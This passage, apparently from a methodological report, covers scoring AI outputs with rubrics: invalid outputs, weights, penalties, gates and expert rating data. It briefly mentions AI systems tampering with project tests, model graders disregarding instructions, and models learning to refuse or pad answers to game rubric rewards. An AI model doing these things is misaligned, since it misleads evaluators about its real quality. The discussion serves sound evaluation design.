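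Failures can also inflate measures of inter-rater agreement. Suppose two experts score A's eight valid proposals, and each gives four 3s and four 5s. They both give a 3 to two proposals and a 5 to two others, but on the remaining four, one expert gives a 3 and the other a 5. Their correlation and kappa are both zero. If we add the two blank pages, which both experts score 1, the correlation and quadratic weighted kappa both rise to 0.64, a kappa usually labelled "substantial", even though the experts still agree no better than chance on the valid proposals.

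If the raters agree about every failure and have the same average and spread on the valid outputs, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{c + (1-\pi)d^2}{v + (1-\pi)d^2},$$

where $c$ is the covariance of the two raters' scores on valid outputs, $v$ is the variance of each rater's scores on them, and $d$ is the distance from the average valid score to the failure score. In the example, $c=0$, $v=1$ and $d=3$. Even one failure in twenty would raise the correlation from zero to 0.31. The gap matters more than the number of failures because it enters as a square.

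The same arithmetic appears in machine translation, although there the agreement is between automatic metrics and human scores, and each data point is a whole translation system. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined 22 English–German systems, two of which were far worse than the rest. One metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two bad ones. Outliers can also lower the correlation. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and the correlation was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation that excludes outliers, because misjudging a terrible system is an important mistake. For expert ratings, this is a reason to keep the failures in the data and report agreement on validity separately from agreement on the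 quality of valid outputs.

Obviously bad outputs cause problems even when they are valid. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected expert ratings of 951 critiques of philosophical and other arguments to test how well language models judge such critiques. They note that adding plainly weak critiques can make most measures of a model's error less informative. Part of the measured error then depends on whether the model gives a hopeless critique exactly the same low score as the expert, even though finding the good critique matters most.

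### Ways to analyse invalid outputs

An evaluator who has marked the failures still has to decide what to do with them. The choice changes the result for A and B:

| Treatment of the two failures | System A | System B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 4.0 | 3.4 | A |
| Count them as 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | neither |
| Count them as 0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | B |
| Rank them below every valid output | wins 40 of 100 pairings | wins 36 of 100 | A, barely |
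| Report validity and quality separately | 80% valid, mean 4.0 | 100% valid, mean 3.4 | depends on the use |

**Exclusion** compares the systems on different tasks. Suppose A failed on the two hardest tasks and B scored 3 on both. B's average on the other eight tasks is then 3.5, and A's lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5. The bias would be larger if B had the same overall average of 3.4 but scored 1 on both hard tasks. B would then average 4.0 on the other eight, and A would have no lead.

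Excluding failures can even reverse a result. In Rubin's invented trial, 20 percent of patients would survive with or without the drug, and the drug raises their quality of life from 700 to 900. Another 40 percent would survive only with the drug, at a quality of 600, and 20 percent only without it, at 800. The rest die either way. Survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug appears to do harm. Yet it helps the patients who would survive either way, the only group for whom the comparison makes sense, and it saves more people than it kills. Its average is lower because it keeps some very ill people alive, just as an AI system can lower its average by attempting hard tasks. The bias need not arise if treatment has no effect on who survives. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* discusses a trial whose treatments did not aim to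 prolong life, and warns that analysing only survivors would have been biased if the treatments had kept frail patients alive.

AI evaluators can give both systems the same tasks and compare their scores on the ones that both completed. This works best with several attempts per task, because outputs vary from run to run. Rubin can't make this comparison directly, because each patient gets only one of the treatments. Nobody can observe who would have survived under both, so Rubin has to estimate it with extra assumptions.

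**A preset value** keeps every task in the comparison, but the result depends on the value chosen. If Rubin's four groups were equal in size and every undefined quality of life were set to 0, the drug's average effect would be $(200 + 600 - 800 + 0)/4 = 0$, and a reader would conclude that it has no effect on quality of life. A preset value also changes the apparent uncertainty. The standard deviation of A's scores is 1.0 among valid outputs, 1.5 if failures count as 1, and 1.8 if they count as 0.

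A preset can also be in the middle of a scale. In the rubric of Cooper and colleagues, "correctness" is the share of a critique that is true, and a critique too unclear to judge gets 0.5. On correctness alone, gibberish would rank above a clear critique that is mostly wrong. One of the researchers' two measures of model error avoids this problem by using only the clarity and overall ratings when the human rater scores clarity below 0.5, because the other ratings may not be meaningful.

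**Worst-rank analysis** places failures below every valid output and uses only the order. *Worst-Rank Score Analysis with Informatively Missing Observations in Clinical Trials* (Lachin, 1999) illustrates it with 80 heart-failure patients who received either the drug vesnarinone or a placebo. The outcome was the change in how long they could exercise, measured at 4, 8 and 12 weeks. By the last test, six patients had died, five of them on placebo, and two more placebo patients had dropped out because their heart failure had worsened. Without these eight patients, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (a test statistic of 1.22, where 1.96 is the usual threshold). With them ranked last, the statistic was 2.19. Lachin assigned them a value of −9,999, but any number below the real results would have given the same statistic because the method never averages the numbers.

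Lachin proves that the test is unbiased if the better treatment improves at least one of the two outcomes and worsens neither. If it improves one and worsens the other, the test has little power to detect a difference. Lachin considers this a minor limitation because a therapy with such opposite effects is of little interest, but it matters a great deal for AI systems such as A and B, which differ in exactly this way. If every output of A is paired with every output of B, A wins 40 pairings, B wins 36 and 24 are ties. Among valid outputs alone, A wins 40 and B wins 16.

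The cardiologist Milton Packer raised a different objection in an editorial that Lachin quotes. He argued that if patients who die are automatically given the worst quality-of-life score, a drug that prolongs life will always seem to make patients feel better. Lachin answers that the test measures the whole course of the disease. That is a fair defence of the test, but it limits how anyone may describe the result. *Functional Loss and Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* makes the same point about combined scores for ALS patients, where the estimated effect no longer reflects physical function alone. Likewise, if an AI system wins a comparison that ranks failed outputs last, that is not evidence that it writes better proposals.

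Failure also need not rank last. Rosenbaum (2006), in *Comment*, accepts that we can't average death with quality-of-life scores, but thinks that each patient can rank it against them. He simulates a trial in which 16 of 325 treated patients die, against 111 of 325 untreated ones. If death is the worst outcome, treatment looks clearly better at the median and near the bottom of the range, but not near the top. For a patient who would rather die than live at a quality below 3.5, treatment still looks better at the median but worse near the bottom, because it leaves some people alive in a state that this patient considers worse than death. A lawyer might similarly prefer a refusal to a fluent memo that relies on an overruled case. Ranking failures last is therefore a judgement about what is worse for the people who will use the output, and the rubric's author should check it with them.

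**Two-stage models** describe validity first and quality second. Statisticians call them hurdle models, and *Crossing the hurdle* (2013) traces them to John Mullahy's work in 1986. For expert ratings, the first stage gives the probability $\pi$ that an output is valid, and the second gives the probability of each score if it is:

$$P(\text{invalid}) = 1-\pi, \qquad P(\text{score}=k) = \pi \, P(k \mid \text{valid}).$$

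The second part can be the threshold model or a Rasch model. *Linked-Tucker Factorized Individualized Regression for Paired Multivariate Categorical Outcomes* (2026) gives a dental example with the same two-part form. One stage estimates whether a tooth has any decay, and the other estimates how severe the decay is in affected teeth.

The rival assumption is that failure is the bottom of the quality scale. The Tobit model, which *Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data* (2026) compares with the hurdle model, applies this assumption by treating a zero as a value too low to detect. This could suit a weak system whose text gradually breaks down into nonsense as tasks get harder. But if a system refuses a proposal because the word "children" triggered a safety filter, the Tobit model would not fit, since the refusal does not show how well the system designs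 studies.

A third type, the zero-inflated model, allows zeros to come from both processes. Ratings have this form if experts give a 1 to both blank pages and terrible proposals. The analyst then has to use a statistical model to infer which 1s mark failed outputs, although the expert could have recorded this by ticking a box.

The second number in a two-stage analysis is biased if read alone, because it covers only the tasks that the system completed. The simplest version also treats the two stages as unrelated. If hard tasks cause both failures and low scores, the model needs linked difficulty terms in both stages. A two-stage analysis also doesn't rank A against B, which is a drawback for anyone who needs a ranking.

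Researchers disagree about whether the second number is a fair comparison. Rubin calls the comparison of survivors "simply wrong in general". Reynders, Thomassen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating treatment effects on longitudinal outcomes with attrition due to death*, defend it if survival is reported alongside it, because who survives is then part of the result. Rubin wants to know what a treatment does to the same people, while Reynders and colleagues want to tell patients what to expect if they choose it. Someone evaluating AI systems can answer both questions by reporting each system's validity rate, its mean among valid outputs, and the comparison on shared tasks. Some trials already run several analyses. The *Detailed statistical analysis plan for a randomised controlled trial* of a hip operation takes patients who would survive either type of surgery as its main group, then repeats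 the analysis with all survivors and again with the worst score assigned to those who died.

### Objections to a separate category

Excluding failed outputs from the quality score could let a system raise that score by failing on hard tasks. This is a good objection, but it has less force if the validity rate is published alongside the score, because each extra failure then lowers that rate. Readers may still sort a leaderboard by quality and ignore the validity rate, so a benchmark that needs one ranking should set the penalty for a failure in advance and state it. Training also needs a single number for each output. If the developer skipped invalid outputs, the model could learn to refuse whenever it expected a low score, so a failure has to receive some low reward, for instance through a gate.

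A user may also not care why an output is useless. If someone needs a proposal that scores at least 4, a blank page and a 3 are equally bad, and the right measure is the share of usable outputs, which is 40 percent for both A and B. For someone who can work with a 3, that share is 80 percent for A and 100 percent for B, although only A ever produces a 5. The evaluator can calculate all of these figures if the ratings keep failures separate, and can still merge the categories later. Splitting a merged category would require rating the outputs again. Useless outputs also waste different amounts of time, since a user notices a blank page at once but may spend an hour on a bad proposal before giving up on it.

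The hardest objection to answer is that separating "invalid" from "lowest" gives raters one more boundary to confuse. Suppose nine outputs average 4.0 and the tenth is a few muddled sentences about water. If a rater gives the tenth a 1, the validity rate is 100 percent and the mean is 3.7. If another rater marks it invalid, the validity rate is 90 percent and the mean is 4.0. Both raters would report a mean of 3.7 if failures counted as 1. Merging the categories does make the average less sensitive to this boundary, so an evaluator with many borderline outputs should report the merged average as well.

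Most blank pages and outright refusals are clearly complete failures, though, and a separate yes/no question helps with the borderline cases. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) put such a question first in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, where annotators checked whether a source supports what an AI system wrote. Annotators first decided whether they could understand the text, and if they could not, they skipped the question about the source. Rashkin and colleagues report moderate to high agreement across conversations, summaries and descriptions of tables. This shows that the two-stage form is workable, but they did not test whether it is better than a single combined question.

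The wording of the yes/no question matters as much as its position. A rater can answer "Does the output propose a study of household water filters?" by pointing to something in the text, whereas "Is this output usable?" is another question about quality and brings back the problem with degree words. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) has a model grader give both a score from 1 to 7 and a yes/no flag for text that ran off topic. A second flag records whether the text later got back on track, which suits an output that fails only in part. But the lowest score still means "degenerate or unusable", so an output that breaks down completely and one that is merely very poor can both get a 1. A form for experts could avoid this by putting the yes/no question first, with a box for the reason for a "no" (blank, unintelligible, refusal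 or wrong task), and showing the quality scale only after a "yes".

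## How weights and penalties change what a score measures: the arithmetic

A valid output can lack something the rubric requires. The water-filter proposal lost only 4 of 14 checklist points for omitting a sample-size argument. A larger weight, a penalty or a gate would lower its score further, but these methods can produce different rankings of the same outputs.

### Five scoring rules

As in the earlier checklist formula, $v_i$ is 1 if item $i$ applies and 0 otherwise. Here $w_i$ is the item's weight, and $M$ is the sum of the positive weights.

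| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $T = \sum_i w_i v_i$ |
| Share of the maximum | $T/M$ |
| Share cut off at zero | $\max(0, T)/M$ |
| Gate with cap $c$ | $\min(T/M,\ c)$ if the condition fails, $T/M$ otherwise |
| All items required | pass if the output has every merit and no fault, fail otherwise |

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning strength in one item can make up for weakness in another. The last rule is conjunctive, because nothing can make up for a missing item. A gate is conjunctive for one condition, but the other items can still make up for each other.

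Dividing by $M$ never changes the order of two outputs on the same task, but it can change which of two systems has the higher average over several tasks. Suppose one system gets 10 of 10 points on a short task and 20 of 40 on a long one, while another gets 5 of 10 and 30 of 40. The second system has more points in total (35 against 30), but the first has the higher average percentage (75 against 62.5) because dividing by $M$ gives each task equal weight.

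Some rubrics combine several rules. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) grades software changes with a weighted sum, but failing an essential item caps the score below full credit, for example at 60 percent. Some tasks also have gates that set the score to zero, for instance if the AI system tampered with the project's tests. The researchers did not use all-or-nothing scoring because four of their seven models earned full credit on only 1 to 4 percent of runs. With partial credit, the same four score between 32 and 40 percent, and one is clearly ahead of the other three.

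### Polish, completeness or minimum acceptability

Suppose a rubric for the water-filter study has four quality items worth 2 points each: a clear hypothesis, a summary of earlier research, a realistic timetable and an itemised budget. The required element, a justification of the sample size, is worth $w$ points. Output X meets all four quality items but lacks the justification, so it gets 8 points. Output Y has the justification but meets only two of the quality items, so it gets $4 + w$ points.

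| Weight of the required element | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | X |
| 2 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | X |
| 4 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | neither |
| 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | Y |

X leads when $w$ is below 4, and Y leads when it is above 4. As the weight rises, the score goes from mostly measuring polish to mostly measuring whether the proposal has its essential elements. Once $w$ exceeds 8, even an output with the justification and no quality items outscores X.

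Now suppose the justification earns nothing, but omitting it loses $p$ points. X gets $8 - p$ and Y gets 4, so they tie again when $p = 4$. Subtracting $p$ for absence is the same as adding $p$ for presence and then subtracting $p$ from every output's score. A penalty therefore ranks outputs in the same order as a weight of the same size, but the percentages differ because a penalty does not raise the maximum. With $w = 6$, X gets 57 percent and Y gets 71. With $p = 6$, they get 25 and 50. A blank page gets 0 percent with the weight and −75 percent with the penalty.

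If failing the gate sets the score to zero, X gets zero however polished it is. The score then measures minimum acceptability first, and quality only among outputs that pass. A gate that only caps the score may not change the order. If $w$ is 1 and the cap is 60 percent, X drops from 89 to 60 percent but still beats Y, which has 56 percent. An author who wants Y to rank higher has to set the cap below Y's score.

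If the rubric requires all five items, both outputs fail. If it requires only the justification, Y passes. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a rule between these two, for health workers in Nigeria training to provide hormonal intrauterine devices. To pass, a trainee had to perform every critical step and at least 80 percent of the others. Under that rule both outputs would fail, X because it lacks the critical element and Y because it has only half of the others.

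The right version depends on who will use the proposal. A researcher who can write the missing paragraph in ten minutes may prefer X, but a funding committee that cannot approve a study without that paragraph needs a gate.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the justification is worth $w/2$ quality items. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indices such as those for national competitiveness, explains that the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one component can substitute for the other. An expert who rates each item's importance from 1 to 10 may not realise that the answers also set these rates. It is safer to show the expert X and Y and ask which is better. A preference for Y means $w$ must be above 4.

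A rubric that lists items without weights or a rule for conflicts may not determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost. The other picks one option and stays within 12 words. If the two items that the first answer meets carry 35 percent of the weight each and the other two carry 15 percent each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes it lose by the same margin. Pan and colleagues accept a winner only if it leads under every weighting that the rubric allows. By that rule, the comparison of X and Y stays open if experts agree only that $w$ is between 3 and 6, but Y wins if they agree that it is between 5 and 8.

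When a rubric leaves out a weight, model graders tend to assume one without saying so. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact item-by-item results for pairs of answers and told them to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better on some item. The models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 such conflicts. In all 577 cases where a model kept its choice after the two answers were swapped, it had picked the answer that won more items, although the instructions forbade picking a winner. Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But a model cannot work out a missing weight by reasoning. When the rubric did not specify the trade-off, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8 percent of 400 conflicts. X beats Y on two items and loses on one, so a grader that counts items would choose X, as if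 $w$ were 2.

The size of penalties relative to rewards also matters in training, because a model can learn to offset a fault with extra merits. Suppose an additional paragraph has a 30 percent chance of meeting another 2-point item and a 10 percent chance of introducing an error with a 3-point penalty. On average it gains 0.6 points and loses 0.3, so padding raises the average score unless the penalty is at least 6 points. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes this problem in rubrics that list many things an answer should contain and only a few that it should avoid. Its remedy is to have the grader raise the weight of each "avoid" item until breaking it loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more of the other items.

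*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a conjunctive rule instead. It groups the items into dimensions and ends each with a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care. A dimension earns credit only if the answer meets all its items and avoids the failure, so extra content within that dimension cannot make up for a missed item or a failure. A strong score on another dimension can still offset the lost credit.

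### Counting one omission twice

A rubric can give credit for an element and also penalise its absence. If output X omits the element and earns 8 points elsewhere, while output Y includes it and earns 4 elsewhere, a weight of $w$ and a penalty of $p$ give X a score of $8 - p$ and Y a score of $4 + w$. X leads only if $w + p$ is below 4. With a weight of 3 and no penalty, X wins by 8 to 7. With a penalty of 3 and no weight, X wins by 5 to 4. With both, Y wins by 7 to 5, because including the element now makes a difference of 6 points. If the author added the penalty only to stress that the element matters, this reversal is accidental. An author who wants a 6-point difference can use a single weight of 6 instead.

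*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its rubrics for military planning briefs. A brief that omits a required point does not earn that item's weight, but no points are deducted. Only specific wrong moves carry penalties.

Two items that describe the same thing have a similar effect. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) deliberately produces flawed rubrics this way, by inserting a copy of an item with the same weight and then rescaling the total. If $w$ is 3, duplicating the justification item raises its share of the points from 27 to 43 percent. X led by 73 percent to 64 before the duplication and trails by 57 percent to 71 after it.

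The items need not be word-for-word duplicates. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recounts a dispute in the 1970s over which bullets the Denver police should use. Policymakers could not agree on how to weight stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, so two researchers suggested equal weights. The two risks were almost perfectly correlated among the available bullets, so equal weights put two thirds of the total on what was nearly a single property. The city accepted the bullet this method selected, which was better than the existing one both at stopping people and at avoiding injury, so the double weight did little harm there. Double weight could matter more where the options are closer.

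### Cutting a score off at zero

If X's score cannot fall below zero, a penalty of 8 points reduces it to zero, and a penalty of 100 has the same effect. An output with only two quality items and no justification reaches zero at a penalty of 4. With any penalty of 8 or more, the two outputs tie, although X has twice as many quality items. Further faults don't lower either score, so a model trained on this score gets no signal that one output is worse than the other.

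The cut-off can also reverse the ranking of two systems by average score. Suppose the first system writes one proposal worth 8 points and another worth −6, while the second writes two proposals worth 2 points each. The first system averages 1 and the second averages 2. If the evaluator replaces the −6 with 0 before averaging, the first system's average rises to 4 and the erratic system ranks higher. Applying the cut-off only to the final averages would not change the order.

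*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which grades answers to clinical questions, raises any negative score to zero. This keeps every score between 0 and 1 and stops one terrible answer from dominating an average. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately allows negative scores, because a wrong answer with added fabrications misleads people and is worse than an unhelpful one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also allow them, and would convert scores to a bounded scale only when a report needs one. That seems the better policy, since analysts can apply a cut-off later but can't recover negative scores that were recorded as zero. Negative scores also let a harmful answer rank below a blank one, provided that the penalties are for errors rather than omissions, since a blank answer omits everything.

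### Nominal and effective weight

An item's nominal weight is the weight written in the rubric, and its effective weight is how much it contributes to differences between totals. *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) uses the term "nominal weight" for Colorado's school ratings. An item that every output meets adds the same number of points to every total, so it doesn't affect the ranking, whatever its nominal weight.

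If a share $q$ of outputs meets an item of weight $w$, the points from that item have a standard deviation of

$$w\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

| | Weight 5, met by 95% | Weight 3, met by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the points | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Chance that two random outputs differ on the item | 9.5% | 50% |
| Average gap between two outputs on the item | 0.48 points | 1.50 points |

The item with the smaller nominal weight has more influence. The other would need a weight of about 6.9 to match its standard deviation.

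Correlations between items complicate this. One common measure of an item's share of the variation in the total $T$ is

$$\frac{w_i \,\mathrm{Cov}(v_i, T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

These shares add up to 1, but an item gets a larger share if outputs that meet it tend to meet the others too. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's unique contribution can be defined unambiguously only if the components are uncorrelated. In the composite indices that *Ratings and rankings* examines, nominal weights hardly ever match the components' measured influence.

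An item with a low effective weight can still be useful. If 95 percent of medical answers include a vital warning, checking for it does little to show which system is best, but it still identifies the 5 percent of answers that could hurt someone. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which scores financial spreadsheets on 129 items, combines judged importance with a "discrimination discount" and fixes the total weight of each category. Discounting items that hardly separate outputs makes sense for a ranking, but discounting a required element would reduce the penalty for a rare and serious omission, so an evaluator should at least report how often each system leaves the element out.

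### The case that weights hardly matter

Psychologists have long argued that choosing exact weights is wasted effort. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, compared equal weights with the best possible weights for predicting an outcome. The comparison assumes that higher values of every predictor go with higher values of the outcome, and that the predictors are uncorrelated or, better, positively correlated. If the best weights for standardised, uncorrelated predictors are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, replacing each with 0.5 loses little of the explained variance. The average loss per predictor equals the average squared error in its weight, $0.5^2/12 = 1/48$, so three predictors lose about 6 percentage points. Wainer's published figure was 1/96 per predictor, half the value calculated here.

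Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, notes that another researcher had corrected the theorem and raises a more damaging objection. A predictor that is uncorrelated with the others and has a weight near 0.5 explains about a quarter of the variance, so four such predictors would explain more than 100% of it. The theorem therefore holds for at most three predictors.

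Dawes had better evidence from a study in which judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas whose weights had the right signs but random sizes averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, and the best possible weights reached 0.69. Weights estimated from some students and tested on others reached 0.57, slightly worse than equal weights. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing what information to use but bad at combining it.

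Tests on AI rubrics mostly suggest that the choice of weights matters little. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use weights from 2 to 9, but a plain count of correct items ranks their twenty models almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.99). *BankerToolBench* (2026) replaced weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with 1, 9, 25 and 100, and separately tripled the weight of each category. Its model rankings stayed fairly stable. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and judgements fixed, varied only how it combined them, and found no consistent improvement.

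Rozeboom also gives a formula for when to expect this. Let $V$ be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and let $\alpha$ be coefficient alpha, which rises with the number of items and their average correlation. (It is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.) The squared correlation between the weighted total and an equally weighted one is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + V^2(1-\alpha)}.$$

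For the rubric with four 2-point items and a required element, assuming the items vary equally, the correlations are:

| Weight of the required element | Uncorrelated items | Closely related items ($\alpha = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Moderate weights on related items barely change the overall ranking, but an extreme weight on an unrelated item changes it a great deal. Rozeboom considers "second-digit precision" in weights generally pointless, so an author need not worry about choosing between a weight of 4 and 5 on a long rubric with related items. The formula can be misleading if the items measure several distinct qualities, because the weights may then favour one quality over another.

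Two sets of weights can also produce highly correlated rankings but reverse a particular comparison. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, tried twelve sets of weights, and the Spearman correlation with the default ranking never fell below 0.95. Yet one comparison involving the model MiniMax-M3 reverses almost exactly at the default weight for editability, just as X and Y change places when $w$ is 4. A small change in a weight can also change whether an output passes. With a pass mark of 70 percent, X passes if $w$ is 3 and fails if it is 4.

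### Where the equal-weights result fails

**Items that trade off** break the assumption of positive correlation. Take two standardised items, $a$ and $b$, with correlation $r$. One rubric scores $2a + b$ and another $a + 2b$. Their totals correlate at

$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}.$$

This is 0.93 if $r$ is 0.5, and 0.80 if the items are uncorrelated, a figure Dawes also gives. It falls to 0.50 if $r$ is −0.5 and to zero if $r$ is −0.8. Thoroughness and brevity can be negatively correlated, and so can polish and completeness if the systems that write most smoothly also leave out the most.

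**Negative weights** are harmless in themselves, because subtracting 3 points for an error ranks outputs exactly as adding 3 points for its absence does. But longer answers tend to contain both more required content and more errors, so answers that score higher on content may score lower on avoiding errors. Changing a weight's sign also matters much more than changing its size. If one expert gives credit for listing alternative treatments and another penalises it as padding, their totals can differ sharply even if they agree on every other item.

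A large penalty also magnifies the effect of disagreements about when to apply it. Gumus's rubric deducts 4 points, from a maximum score of 10 to 12, for citing an irrelevant source. On one set of answers, the first model grader applied this penalty to 1 percent and a second grader to 43 percent. When the four agents could search for the published review that held the answer, the first grader's scores did not differ enough for Gumus to rank any agent above another, but the second grader's scores separated three pairs. Without the penalty, neither grader's scores separated any pair.

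**Gates** fall outside the result because they are not weighted sums. Suppose system C averages 7 of the 8 quality points and includes the required element in 80 percent of its outputs, while system D averages 6 and includes it in 98 percent. Assume quality is unrelated to whether the element is present. With $w = 2$, C leads by 8.6 points to 7.96, and doubling $w$ to 4 leaves C ahead by 10.2 to 9.92. But if $w$ stays at 2 and a gate sets the score to zero when the element is missing, D leads, averaging $0.98 \times 8 = 7.84$ to C's $0.80 \times 9 = 7.2$.

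## What repeated ratings by experts show

The threshold model predicts that careful experts will often choose neighbouring scores, but it does not predict how much of their disagreement a better rubric could remove. To find out, researchers have to collect several ratings of the same text and ask the raters why their scores differ. Two teams published such data in the summer of 2026, one on critiques of philosophical and other arguments and one on proposals for AI safety research.

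### Critiques rated on seven dimensions

The dataset of critiques by Cooper and colleagues is now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). It covers questions such as whether utilitarianism is right or which voting rule is best, which have no answer key and no agreed method for finding one. The researchers rate arguments instead of conclusions because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about an argument. For example, a critic of utilitarianism can accept that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness doesn't apply to a version of the theory that covers only finite cases.

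Each item is a position and a critique of it. Cooper and colleagues wrote up the first version in September 2025 and posted it in July 2026. It covers 442 positions. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five colleagues rated between 25 and 211 each. Rating a short item takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Raters score seven dimensions from 0 to 1, and most dimensions have anchors at both ends and in the middle.

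| Dimension | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality: how much the position depends on the claims under attack | The claims don't matter to the position | Losing them would weaken it noticeably | The position collapses without them |
| Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims | Does not weaken them | Weakens them substantially | Refutes them completely |
| Correctness: how much of the critique is true | Every statement is wrong | Half the statements are wrong | No statement is wrong |
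| Clarity: whether a reader can pin down the meaning | Almost impossible to understand | The direction is visible, but the text is vague or ambiguous | Reasonably precise |
| Dead weight: how much contributes nothing to the argument | None | About half | All of it |
| Single issue: whether the critique sticks to one point | Several independent points | No anchor, but a passing mention of another issue falls in between | One point |
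| Overall | No real problem for the position, or too unclear to make sense of | A significant problem, or a refutation with major faults | A refutation that is also well made |

A high score for dead weight is bad, while a high single-issue score is neither good nor bad. The rubric also scores correctness separately from strength. Adding a false aside to a sound critique lowers its correctness but not its strength. A critique made up of true but trivial remarks can have perfect correctness and little effect on the position. Appeals to authority and generic complaints that the position fails to justify its claims earn no credit for strength.

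For the overall score, raters multiply strength by centrality, then adjust the result for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in a muddled text might get 0.5 instead of 1.

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Three raters gave the critique strength scores of 0, 0 and 0.10 and overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true. The same three raters each gave this critique a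 strength score of 1, and their overall scores ranged from 0.95 to 1.

### Strength and centrality as a product

The rubric defines both strength and centrality as shares of lost confidence. Suppose a position argues that X and Y each have an independent 50 percent chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z is 75 percent likely. If X is false, the probability of Z drops to 50 percent, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1 and the product is 1/3. If it makes X half as likely, its strength is 1/2 and Z drops to 62.5 percent, a loss of one sixth, which equals $1/3 \times 1/2$.

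Suppose the critique that refutes X also makes a weak remark about Y. A rater who counts the remark as an attack will score centrality at 1, because the critique then targets everything the position rests on. That rater must lower strength to 1/3, because the critique still removes only a third of the reader's confidence. A rater who ignores the remark will keep centrality at 1/3 and strength at 1. The two raters differ by two thirds of the scale on both dimensions, even though they agree about how much damage the critique does.

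Two raters also scored a critique of approval voting differently on centrality and strength but gave it the same overall score, 0.35. The critique argues that voters still have to think strategically under this system, which lets them vote for as many candidates as they like. One rater gave it a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, for a product of 0.34. The other gave 0.34 and 0.94, for a product of 0.32.

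Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they do not try to settle disagreements about either dimension alone. They compare models with experts only on the product of the two scores, which, unlike a weighted sum, is zero whenever either score is zero. They kept both questions on the form because the split helps raters think and helps colleagues understand a rating. In any decomposed rubric, low agreement on single items may likewise overstate how much the raters disagree, so the rubric's author should check whether the items make sense separately before rewriting their anchors.

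### Measuring the distance between two ratings

To compare a model's rating with an expert's, the researchers use a weighted average of the differences, which they call the custom weighted loss. Let $\Delta$ stand for the difference between the model's and the expert's score on a dimension, and let $\Delta_{\text{product}}$ be the difference in strength times centrality. If the expert gives clarity a score of at least 0.5, the loss is

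$$0.5|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.2|\Delta_{\text{product}}| + 0.1|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}| + 0.1|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}| + 0.05|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}| + 0.05|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|.$$

If the expert's clarity score is below 0.5, the loss is

$$0.5|\Delta_{\text{overall}}| + 0.5|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}|.$$

Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the failed critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument a strength of 0.9, a correctness of 1 and an overall score of 0.9, where Cooper had given 0 for all three. They agreed on everything else, so the loss is $0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73$.

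A wholly unclear critique gets a preset correctness of 0.5, which the switch leaves out of the comparison. Under the longer formula, a model that gave such a critique a correctness of 0 would lose 0.05 for disagreeing with the preset.

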